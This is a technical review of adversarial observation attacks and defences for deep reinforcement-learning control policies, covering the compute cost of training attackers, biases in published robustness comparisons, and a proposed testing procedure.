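Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each victim. They tried learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those used to train the victim (or, for ATLA victims, the attacker in the training loop), with and without gradually reducing them during training. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers per victim.

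Sun and colleagues tested how much the settings matter by running both methods on Walker2d with 216 combinations of settings and the usual budget of 0.05. Only one of the 216 direct attackers lowered the victim's return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. The ordinary walker's return is 4,472 without an attack and 3,007 under random noise, so most of these attackers did less damage than noise.

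With PA-AD, about 10% of the combinations brought the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. The method is still unreliable, but a tester can expect to get a strong attacker after a few attempts.

Suppose a tester tries combinations from this grid in random order and stops at the first attacker that brings the return below 2,000. With the direct attacker, this takes 108 attempts on average, or about 210 GPU-hours. With PA-AD, it takes five attempts and about seven GPU-hours. Training a single attacker on Walker2d is only 24% faster with PA-AD, but the full search takes about one-thirtieth of the GPU-hours.

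The next table estimates the cost of the full searches by multiplying the number of attackers by the steps and hours that Sun and colleagues report for one. Zhang and colleagues may have used runs of a different length, so the first two rows are only a rough guide:

| Search | Attackers | Estimated steps | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, direct, Walker2d | 100–200 | 200–400 million | 190–380 |
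| Zhang and colleagues, direct, Ant | 100–200 | 500 million–1 billion | 490–980 |
| Sun and colleagues, PA-AD, Walker2d | 50 | 100 million | 73 |
| Sun and colleagues, PA-AD, Ant | 50 | 250 million | 188 |
| Walker2d grid, direct | 216 | 430 million | 415 |
| Walker2d grid, PA-AD | 216 | 430 million | 315 |

By this estimate, testing one ordinary walker with the direct attacker takes 100 to 200 times as many steps as training the walker did. This is still feasible for a laboratory. The runs are independent, so 415 GPU-hours takes about 17 days on one GPU or less than a day on 20.

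The large tests of 2026 trained 600 direct attackers and 1,296 PA-AD attackers against each victim. If each run took as long as the ones above, testing a single walker would take about 3,000 GPU-hours.

Results also vary by chance, so one attacker per combination of settings may not be enough. On their small grid, Venkatesh and colleagues trained three DQN attackers in the same way against three ordinary victims. When they ran each attacker on 500 ordinary victims, the three average returns had a mean of −612 and a standard deviation of 158. They concluded that a single attacker is a poor measure of a victim's robustness.

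Reusing the same 21 attackers on victims from all 500 training runs limited attacker training to 4.2 million steps, or 200,000 per attacker. Training a separate set of 21 for every run would have taken 2.1 billion steps.

### What gradient attacks cost

The fast gradient sign method needs no training and computes one gradient per attacked step, so 50 episodes of up to 1,000 steps require at most 50,000 gradients. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, MinBest with momentum, the critic attack and MAD used ten gradient steps per frame against ordinary Atari victims, and every heuristic used 30 against robust ones. At 30 steps per frame, a test of 50,000 frames takes 1.5 million gradients but no extra environment steps. Training one direct attacker on Walker2d takes 40 times as many environment steps as those 50 test episodes.

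Heuristics also have fewer settings to choose. For the momentum attack, Sun and colleagues tried four values of μ and found only minor differences.

Robust Sarsa falls between the two kinds of attack. It also needs a search, which covered 30 value functions per victim in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but each attempt can take far fewer resources than training an attacker. The value functions describe the unattacked victim, so the same recorded episodes could in principle serve all 30. PPO attackers cannot share data this way because each must learn from the results of its own current perturbations and collect a new batch after every update.

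During the attack, however, a trained direct attacker computes each perturbation with one forward pass through its own small network, without running the victim's network or computing any gradients. PA-AD needs a forward pass through its director and at least one gradient of the victim.

| Attack | Preparation for one attempt | Attempts per victim | Work at each attacked step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | None | 1 | One gradient |
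| Projected gradient descent | None | 1 | 10 to 30 gradients |
| Robust Sarsa | Recorded episodes and a new value function | 30 | Several gradients |
| PA-AD | 2 to 5 million steps on the robots | 50 | One forward pass and one or more gradients |
| Direct learned attacker | 2 to 5 million steps on the robots | 100 to 200 | One forward pass |

Speed during the attack matters most when the victim is slow. Venkatesh and colleagues timed an ordinary CartPole policy at 0.034 milliseconds per decision. A defended policy, which checks 16 possible true states before it acts, took 1.14 milliseconds. Their search attack runs the victim on 32 false observations per step. Tried one after another, these would take about 1 millisecond per step against the ordinary policy and about 36 against the defended one. CartPole's simulated time between actions is 20 milliseconds, so on a real pole the search against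 the defended policy would be too slow unless it ran in parallel. A slow victim makes a trained attacker take longer to train but doesn't slow its attack.

The search can also use more victim evaluations than training does. An episode in the continuous gridworld lasts up to 100 steps, so a 50-episode test with 32 candidates per step can take 160,000 evaluations. The trained attacker, which did about as much damage there, was trained for 40,000 steps. But the search's evaluations require no extra environment steps.

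### When the reward tells the attacker nothing

These costs assume that the attacker can tell from its reward which perturbations work. A walking robot earns reward continuously as it moves forward, so a perturbation that slows it slightly changes the reward almost immediately. Other tasks give the attacker much less feedback.

In CartPole, for example, the victim earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The attacker therefore receives −1 at every step until the pole falls, whatever it does. If the pole never falls during training, all episodes have the same return, so no perturbation looks better than any other.

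Venkatesh and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked five CartPole victims that choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Each attacker trained for 40,000 steps, which is only 80 episodes if the pole always stays up. Against four of the five victims, the attacker never ended an episode early during training.

Those same four victims scored the maximum of 500 under random noise, while the fifth averaged 417. An untrained attacker behaves much like noise, so it probably had almost no chance of finding a perturbation that worked against the first four.

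A tester can *shape* the reward, which means adding or substituting a signal that arrives earlier. The substitute reward that Venkatesh and colleagues used on CartPole, mentioned in the previous section, was

|θ| + 0.1|x|,

where θ is the angle of the pole and x is the position of the cart.

This helped only partly. The number of victims that the attacker never toppled in training fell from four to two. In the test, only the fifth victim scored below 500. Its return was 100, compared with 500 against the attacker trained with the original reward. Shaping also requires the tester to know in advance what failure looks like, which is easy for a pole on a cart but harder for a policy whose dangerous states nobody has identified.

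The underpowered car is another example. The direct attacker lowered the return only to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45. The victim loses 1 point per step until the car leaves the valley or 200 steps have passed, so an attacker learns only at the end of the episode whether it delayed the car.

PA-AD receives the same uninformative reward but has less to explore. The car has three possible actions, so the director chooses among only three targets, which makes it easier to tell which choices led to a delayed reward. The direct attacker has to choose two continuous numbers, and many of its choices do not change the car's action.

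### Access as a cost

A developer testing a policy already has its network and a simulator. Sun and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are natural in this setting, and that ignoring the victim's gradients needlessly makes the attacker's problem harder. For an intruder, getting access to the network and simulator may take the most effort.

The direct learned attacker needs no gradients, but it must query the victim once per training step. Training one attacker on Walker2d takes 2 million queries, and training the grid of 216 attackers takes about 430 million.

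Falls do no harm in a simulator, but training an attacker on a real robot would cause many of them. Each Walker2d step represents 0.008 seconds, so 2 million steps would take about 4.4 hours of walking, not counting the time to pick the robot up. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so there would be at least 2,000 episodes, many ending in a fall. The whole grid would take 40 days. An intruder could hardly practise on a working robot for this long without anyone noticing, so they would need a copy of the victim.

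Other methods need less practice against the victim. The snooping attack of Inkawhich and colleagues learns from recordings of the victim. For a comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained its imitator on 100 episodes, or at most 100,000 steps. That is at most a twentieth of the steps used to train one direct attacker, but the resulting attack was much weaker. The demonstration-guided attack from the previous section never practises against the victim. However, it was built to cause safety violations, so its results do not show whether such limited access is enough to find the lowest return.

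PA-AD could also work without the victim's gradients. Sun and colleagues suggest training a substitute agent on the same task, computing perturbations for the substitute, and applying them to the real victim. The attacker would also have to train the substitute, and would lose the guarantee that the best director gives the strongest attack. Sun and colleagues left this version for future work.

### What theory says about the number of samples

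*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* proves that an attacker can learn an optimal attack without knowing the dynamics or the victim's policy in advance, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. The proof treats the victim as part of the attacker's environment, as described earlier. This new environment is only polynomially larger than the original, so existing bounds for reinforcement learning apply to it.

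On a small grid, the attacker has few combinations to try. The 5 × 5 grid of Venkatesh and colleagues has 25 cells, and the attacker can report at most five positions from each, so there are at most 125 combinations of true and reported positions. Their attackers trained for 200,000 steps, an average of at least 1,600 per combination.

The bound is much less useful for a robot. If each of the walker's 17 readings could take just ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ states, and collecting a number of samples proportional to that would be infeasible. The bound is polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of readings. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the failed attackers in the Walker2d grid.

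The problem is even larger when the victim has a memory. The defended victims on the 5 × 5 grid keep a list of the positions they could be in. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible lists, although most never occur in practice.

The paper also covers *linear* environments, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. If the victim's action probabilities have the same form, the attacker's environment is also linear, with at most one more feature than the larger of the original environment's and the victim's feature sets. The attacker can then learn an optimal attack efficiently, regardless of the number of states.

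The proof depends on splitting each step of the attacker's environment into four smaller ones, so that no single transition includes both the victim's choice and the simulator's response. Each of these is described by a linear function, and a step that included both would multiply the two functions together, making the transition probabilities quadratic. The paper also replaces the discount factor γ with its fourth root, about 0.9975 when γ is 0.99, so that four small steps discount as much as one original step. Neural networks do not generally produce action probabilities of this linear form, so the result does not cover the victims in the robot and Atari tests.

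Defending is harder than attacking in this theory. Finding even an approximately optimal policy against observation attacks is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The victim has to act without knowing the true state, while the attacker sees everything.

### Putting an attacker in the training loop

ATLA alternates between training the policy and training the direct learned attacker. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, each policy update used one batch of steps and each attacker update used another, so ATLA took twice as many steps as ordinary training for the same number of policy updates.

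The policy may also need more updates, because it is learning against an opponent that keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues saved copies of their strongest ATLA policies, those with a memory and the SA penalty, during training and attacked them with Robust Sarsa:

| Return under Robust Sarsa | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 40% of training | 631 | 1,744 | 3,986 | 1,903 |
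| After 60% of training | 1,089 | 739 | 4,911 | 3,040 |
| At the end | 2,244 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 4,136 |

For the three smaller robots, 40% of training is 2 million steps, the length of an ordinary run. Stopping there would have lost much of the robustness on Hopper and Walker2d, although Walker2d was less robust at 60% than at 40%.

A more efficient attacker can shorten this process. Sun and colleagues trained ATLA and PA-ATLA, which uses PA-AD in the loop, for 2 million steps on the smaller robots and 5 million on Ant. The table compares their returns under PA-AD with those of ATLA victims that trained for 5 million and 10 million steps:

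| Victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, shorter training | 477 | 516 | 856 | −18 |
| PA-ATLA, shorter training | 1,024 | 1,072 | 1,670 | 2,403 |
| ATLA, full training | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |

With the shorter training, PA-ATLA did at least about twice as well as ATLA on every robot. On Ant, it also did far better than an ATLA victim with twice as much training. But this test favours PA-ATLA, because it was trained against PA-AD, the attacker used in the test. Under the direct learned attacker, the fully trained ATLA victims scored higher than PA-ATLA on all four robots.

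Results also vary between training runs, which further multiplies the training needed. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims for each method and robot and reported the one with median robustness. They chose it by ranking all 21 under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and used the learned attacker only on that victim. Training 100 to 200 attackers against each of the 21 would have taken roughly 4 to 8 billion steps on each of the smaller robots.

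*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR to avoid training an attacker. Its second value function, described earlier, can learn from steps the policy has already taken, including old ones, whereas ATLA has to run the attacker to collect new data.

WocaR adds some computation. Convex relaxation takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary pass through the network. With continuous torques, WocaR then takes 50 gradient steps to find the worst action that an attacker could induce. Zhang and colleagues found that the relaxation required too much computation for policies with an LSTM memory, so they applied the SA penalty with two noisy gradient steps instead.

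Liang and colleagues report that, on the three smaller robots, WocaR needed half as many steps as the ATLA methods and half the training time of the best earlier method. On Ant, it needed 25% fewer steps and 32% less time. On Atari, they compared it with RADIAL and SA-DQN, which, like WocaR, don't train an attacker. Training for 6 million frames took 18 hours with WocaR, 17 with RADIAL and 35 with SA-DQN.

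Liang and colleagues also report that on Walker2d, WocaR's return under the strongest attack was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's. Their full method includes a penalty on changes in the policy's output, with more weight on states where a bad action would do the most harm. The closest match in the large tests of 2026 is therefore WocaR with the SA penalty, whose return never fell below 4,444. Plain WocaR, which lacks such a penalty, fell to 185 in those tests, while PA-ATLA fell only to 1,624. The saving in training does not seem to have reduced robustness.

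WocaR's second value function also gives an indication of robustness that takes little computation. During training on Walker2d and Ant, its estimates followed the same trend as the actual return under PA-AD. The estimates are on a different scale from the return because the algorithm normalises rewards, so they can show whether a policy is becoming more robust but not how much return it would keep under attack. Liang and colleagues still had to train attackers to measure that.

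## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Most trained attackers are weak, so experimenters train many and report the strongest, but they usually run a heuristic such as MAD only once. This is the most obvious objection to the published comparisons, but it cannot explain the large gaps on HalfCheetah and Ant. The more serious problems are that most results rest on a single victim, and that an attacker lacking some of the victim's information can make a weak policy look robust.

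### Unequal numbers of tries

Zhang and colleagues picked the strongest of 100 to 200 direct learned attackers and the strongest of 30 versions of Robust Sarsa, but tried only one version of MAD.

In defence of this, MAD has few settings to tune, so extra tries would probably add little. They might still help somewhat, because MAD starts its search from random noise, and different starts can lead to different perturbations. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) warns that a gradient attack from a single random start can underestimate the possible damage. To check for this, the paper runs the attack from five starts and reports the lowest success rate. Doing the same with MAD would take five times as many gradient computations but no training.

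Extra tries matter more for attacks with many settings, because the best settings differ between victims. Andam and colleagues ran 432 versions of PA-AD against policies trained with six different defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each defence. An experimenter who tunes an attacker on one victim and reuses the settings on another may therefore overestimate the second victim's robustness.

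Uneven tuning could affect some of the results for PA-ATLA, the defence that trains a policy against PA-AD. Sun and colleagues chose the strongest of 50 PA-AD attackers, but they describe running the direct learned attacker with the settings that worked best for training an ordinary PPO policy, so it may have had less tuning against the PA-ATLA victims than PA-AD did. Their figures for the ordinary, SA-PPO and fully trained ATLA victims don't have this problem, because they match those from the larger search by Zhang and colleagues.

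Experimenters also tune defences, which biases results the other way. Andam and colleagues tried many settings for each defence, attacked the resulting policies, and kept the setting that did best under the full set of attacks. The highest of several noisy results is likely to be too high. Because the study treated all the defences alike, this bias should affect their ranking less than their returns.

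### The lowest of many averages

Suppose a tester has 100 attackers, and the victim's true average return is 1,000 under each of them. Returns from individual episodes have a standard deviation of 500. If the tester runs each attacker for 50 episodes, the measured averages will typically be off by 500/√50, or about 71 points. The lowest of the 100 averages will be about 823 on average, so a tester who reports that result as the strongest attack will overstate its effect by about 177 points.

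The expected result depends on the number of attackers and episodes:

| Equally strong attackers | Lowest average, 50 episodes each | Lowest average, 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 856 | 968 |
| 100 | 823 | 960 |
| 200 | 806 | 957 |

The same bias affects the tuning of ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the bias grows with the number of settings tried, shrinks with the number of runs per setting, and often makes published results highly optimistic.

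The example assumes that all the attackers are equally strong, which makes the bias as large as possible. If one attacker is far stronger than the rest, luck has little to do with its selection. In the grid of 216 direct attackers on Walker2d, only one brought the return below 2,000, so it would have come first on almost any set of episodes.

Even assuming equal strength, the bias is too small to explain the largest gaps. With 200 attackers, it would be about 170 points for the ordinary Ant victim, where the direct attacker beat Robust Sarsa by 1,140. On Walker2d, the bias would be about 200 points, and the gap is only 250. But choosing the best of 30 versions of Robust Sarsa could have lowered its result by about 190 points, so the two biases would nearly cancel.

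The solution to the bias is to choose the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and then run it again on a fresh set. In the example, its new average would be about 1,000. Averaging over all the attackers would also remove the bias, but it would not measure the worst-case return, which is by definition a minimum and matters because an intruder needs only one attacker that works.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this two-stage procedure for tuning algorithms, with many more runs in the second stage. It also notes that although the second stage gives an accurate figure for the chosen setting, another setting may have been better. In an attack test, the average from the fresh runs is therefore still a fair estimate of what one real attacker can do, but the search may have missed a stronger attacker.

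An experimenter can show that a particular victim is vulnerable by running the same trained attacker on new episodes. To show that PA-AD is a better method than MAD, the experimenter should also train new attackers with the chosen settings, preferably against new victims. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) shows that settings can overfit to the random seeds used for tuning, and recommends separate seeds for the final test.

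The *RoAd-RL* software calculates each episode's seed as 10,007 times the experiment's seed plus the episode's number (modulo 2³¹). A tester can therefore easily run every attack on the same episodes, then change the experiment's seed to get new ones.

### Unequal access

The direct learned attacker doesn't use the victim's gradients, while PA-AD and most heuristics do. Both learned attackers also use the victim's rewards, while MAD and MinBest don't. A difference in damage may therefore come from the information available to each attacker rather than from whether it was trained.

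On the robots, this makes the direct attacker's results more impressive. It beat MAD and Robust Sarsa on every ordinary victim without a memory, although both attacks had access to gradients. The direct attacker failed on Atari, but PA-AD succeeded there with the help of gradients, so the failure doesn't show that learning is useless. Sun and colleagues themselves recommend the direct attacker for black-box attacks on tasks with short observations.

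PA-AD and MAD are the most evenly matched attacks to compare, since both use the victim's gradients and PA-AD behaves roughly like MAD before its director has learned anything. On the ordinary Ant victim, MAD reduced the return to 1,759, while a trained PA-AD reduced it to −2,580. Most of this difference probably comes from training, although the PA-AD result is also the best from 50 attackers.

Any attack within the budget that lowers the return reveals a real weakness, so a developer looking for a policy's weaknesses can ignore whether the attacks had equal access. Unequal access matters when someone uses the results to explain why learned attackers win, or to predict what an intruder could do.

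### One victim per row

Zhang and colleagues give the ordinary Hopper victim's return under the direct attacker as 636 ± 9. The 9 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes, so this policy does almost equally badly every time. That deviation does not measure how much the return would vary between Hopper policies trained the same way from different random seeds.

Victims trained with the same defence from different random seeds can perform alike on average under attack but quite differently in the worst case. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* trained one of its defences from three seeds. The average success rates under attack were 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but the success rates in the worst attacked condition were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

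*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* trained ordinary and SA-PPO policies at least 15 times on each robot task and attacked all of them. A conference reviewer still asked for standard deviations across training runs and called the attacks "quite weak". The PA-AD attack later made an SA-PPO policy on Ant walk backwards, which supports the second criticism.

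In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues ranked 21 victims by their robustness to the older attacks and ran the learned attacker only on the median one. This avoids reporting an unusually robust victim. But that victim may not have median robustness to the learned attacker, because two policies that lose the same amount of reward to Robust Sarsa could lose very different amounts to a learned attacker.

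This doesn't obviously favour either kind of attack, but it means the gap in each row is a single measurement, with no indication of how much it would vary across the other 20 victims. The learned attacker's advantage on HalfCheetah and Ant appears for several kinds of victim, so it is much stronger evidence than a reversal of a few hundred points on one walker.

Andam and colleagues trained three victims for each defence. Their averages also differ from those in the earlier papers because they use the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the returns. This limits the influence of unusual episodes, but it can hide failures. If a walker scores 200 in a fifth of its episodes and 4,500 in the rest, its ordinary mean is 3,640 but its interquartile mean is 4,500.

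### Averages over attacks, and shared code

Sun and colleagues also summarise each robust policy by its average return across five attacks, one of which is random noise. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA (3,259 compared with 3,178), but its lowest return is worse (1,042 compared with 1,224). Random noise raised the SA-PPO victim's return, and excluding it would give ATLA the higher average too.

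Andam and colleagues found the same problem when they ran 432 versions of PA-AD against five policies. A policy that failed catastrophically against some attackers ranked above one that never did, on both the mean and the median across attackers. They recommend reporting the minimum, or the average over the strongest few per cent of attackers (*conditional value at risk*).

How results are summarised across attackers can change the ranking of defences. On Walker2d, Advis, which was proposed in the same paper as the comparison, did better than the SA penalty when results were averaged over the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when the average covered a larger share. An average over the strongest few per cent is less sensitive to one lucky result than the minimum, but it depends on how many useless attackers the tester includes, because adding more of them makes the strongest 2%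 a larger group.

Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their code is often related. Andam and colleagues report that an error in the noisy gradient search of the original SA code carried over to all later codebases, and that the published WocaR code omits the weights on important states described in its paper. They reimplemented the methods and attacks, so their results are a more independent check than rerunning the old code.

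### An experiment with 500 victims

Venkatesh and colleagues avoided the problem of relying on a single victim by using a very small task, the 5 × 5 grid described earlier. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the gold, and loses 10 for reaching the bomb. Each episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell.

Repeating the training with 500 random seeds produced ordinary victims and several defended versions. The full defence, from Sun and Zheng, acts on a *belief*, which is the list of cells where the agent could be. Fifteen of the 21 trained attackers received only the agent's true cell as input. The other six also received the belief, as 25 yes-or-no values.

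As mentioned earlier, the results of the three attackers trained against ordinary victims had a standard deviation of 158 points. For the other types of victim, the standard deviation ranged from 3 to 146. The attackers were tested on so many victims, with 100 episodes on each, that luck in the test episodes cannot explain the large differences. The three attackers had each trained against a different victim, so the differences reflect both chance in training and the choice of training victim.

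These are the average returns for the ordinary victims and the full defence. In the rows marked "lowest", Venkatesh and colleagues took the minimum for each victim separately before averaging over the 500:

| Test | Ordinary victims | Full defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7 | −687 |
| Average of three attackers that see only the true cell | −612 | −159 |
| Average of three attackers that also see the belief | not applicable | −435 |
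| Lowest of the 15 attackers without the belief | −969 | −496 |
| Lowest of those 15 and no attack | −969 | −719 |
| Lowest of all 21 and no attack | −969 | −744 |

The defence seemed to have a 453-point advantage (−159 compared with −612) when the attackers could not see the belief, but this fell to 177 points when they could. Testing against a learned attacker can therefore overstate robustness, as testing against a weak heuristic can. The ordinary victims keep no belief, so hiding it from the attackers affects only the defended side of the comparison and makes the defence look better than it is.

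The defended victims also did worse with no attack than under either group of three attackers. A tester who looked only at the 15 attackers without the belief would have concluded that the lowest return was −496, but reporting the true cell at every step gives −687.

The size of these effects may be specific to the task. A one-cell error is large on a 5 × 5 grid, and Venkatesh and colleagues reused attackers on victims that the attackers had not been trained against. But the same problem could arise with any victim that has a memory, including the strongest ATLA policies. The attackers that Zhang and colleagues trained against those policies could only infer the contents of the victim's memory.

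On CartPole, a very simple attack caused damage that trained attackers did not. It adds a constant error to the readings of the pole's angle and angular speed for the whole episode. Each error is independently set to −ε, 0 or +ε, which gives nine versions. The strongest lowered the average return of five ordinary victims from 500 to 179, while a step-by-step search over the same nine options lowered it only to 403.

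A defended version of the same policies had a return of 500 under both random noise and a search over 32 random perturbations, and the trained attacker never ended an episode early against it. But the strongest constant error lowered its return to 429. These tests used only 20 episodes per victim, and the reported figures are the lowest of nine results, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a faulty sensor could produce a constant error, and testing one takes almost no computation.

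### A better test

These findings support the following procedure for testing a policy:

1. **Run several simple attacks.** Include the true observation, random noise, constant errors, gradient attacks from several random starts, and a well-tuned Robust Sarsa where it applies. This guards against depending on one objective that the defence happens to resist, and against missing damage that needs no training to find.

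2. **Train several attackers of more than one kind against this victim.** Vary both the settings and the random seeds. This guards against settings that worked only on another policy, and against a single failed training run. A smaller search may be enough for a first look. When Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 random settings for Robust Sarsa, none beat the best of their 432, but the results came closer as the number grew.

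3. **Give the attackers the victim's memory.** If the victim keeps a belief or a recurrent state, the attacker should be able to read it. This guards against mistaking hidden information for robustness.

4. **Check that each attacker learned something.** Compare it with random noise, and check whether its training episodes ever differed in return. On CartPole, for example, a perfect score against an attacker that never toppled the pole in training was not evidence of robustness. The tester should report how many attackers failed this check.

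5. **Choose the strongest attack, then run it on fresh episodes.** This removes the bias from picking the lowest of many averages. The tester should report the ordinary mean along with the spread, so that occasional disasters remain visible.

6. **Repeat the test on several victims trained from different seeds.** Choose them before seeing any attack results, and report the return for each. This guards against drawing conclusions about a training method from one lucky or unlucky policy. If the budget allows only a few victims, it is better to attack all of them with the learned attackers than to screen a larger number with weaker attacks.

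7. **Certify the policy's actions where possible.** This guards against attackers that nobody has trained. The tester should report the clean return beside the certificate, because a policy that ignores its observations would pass.
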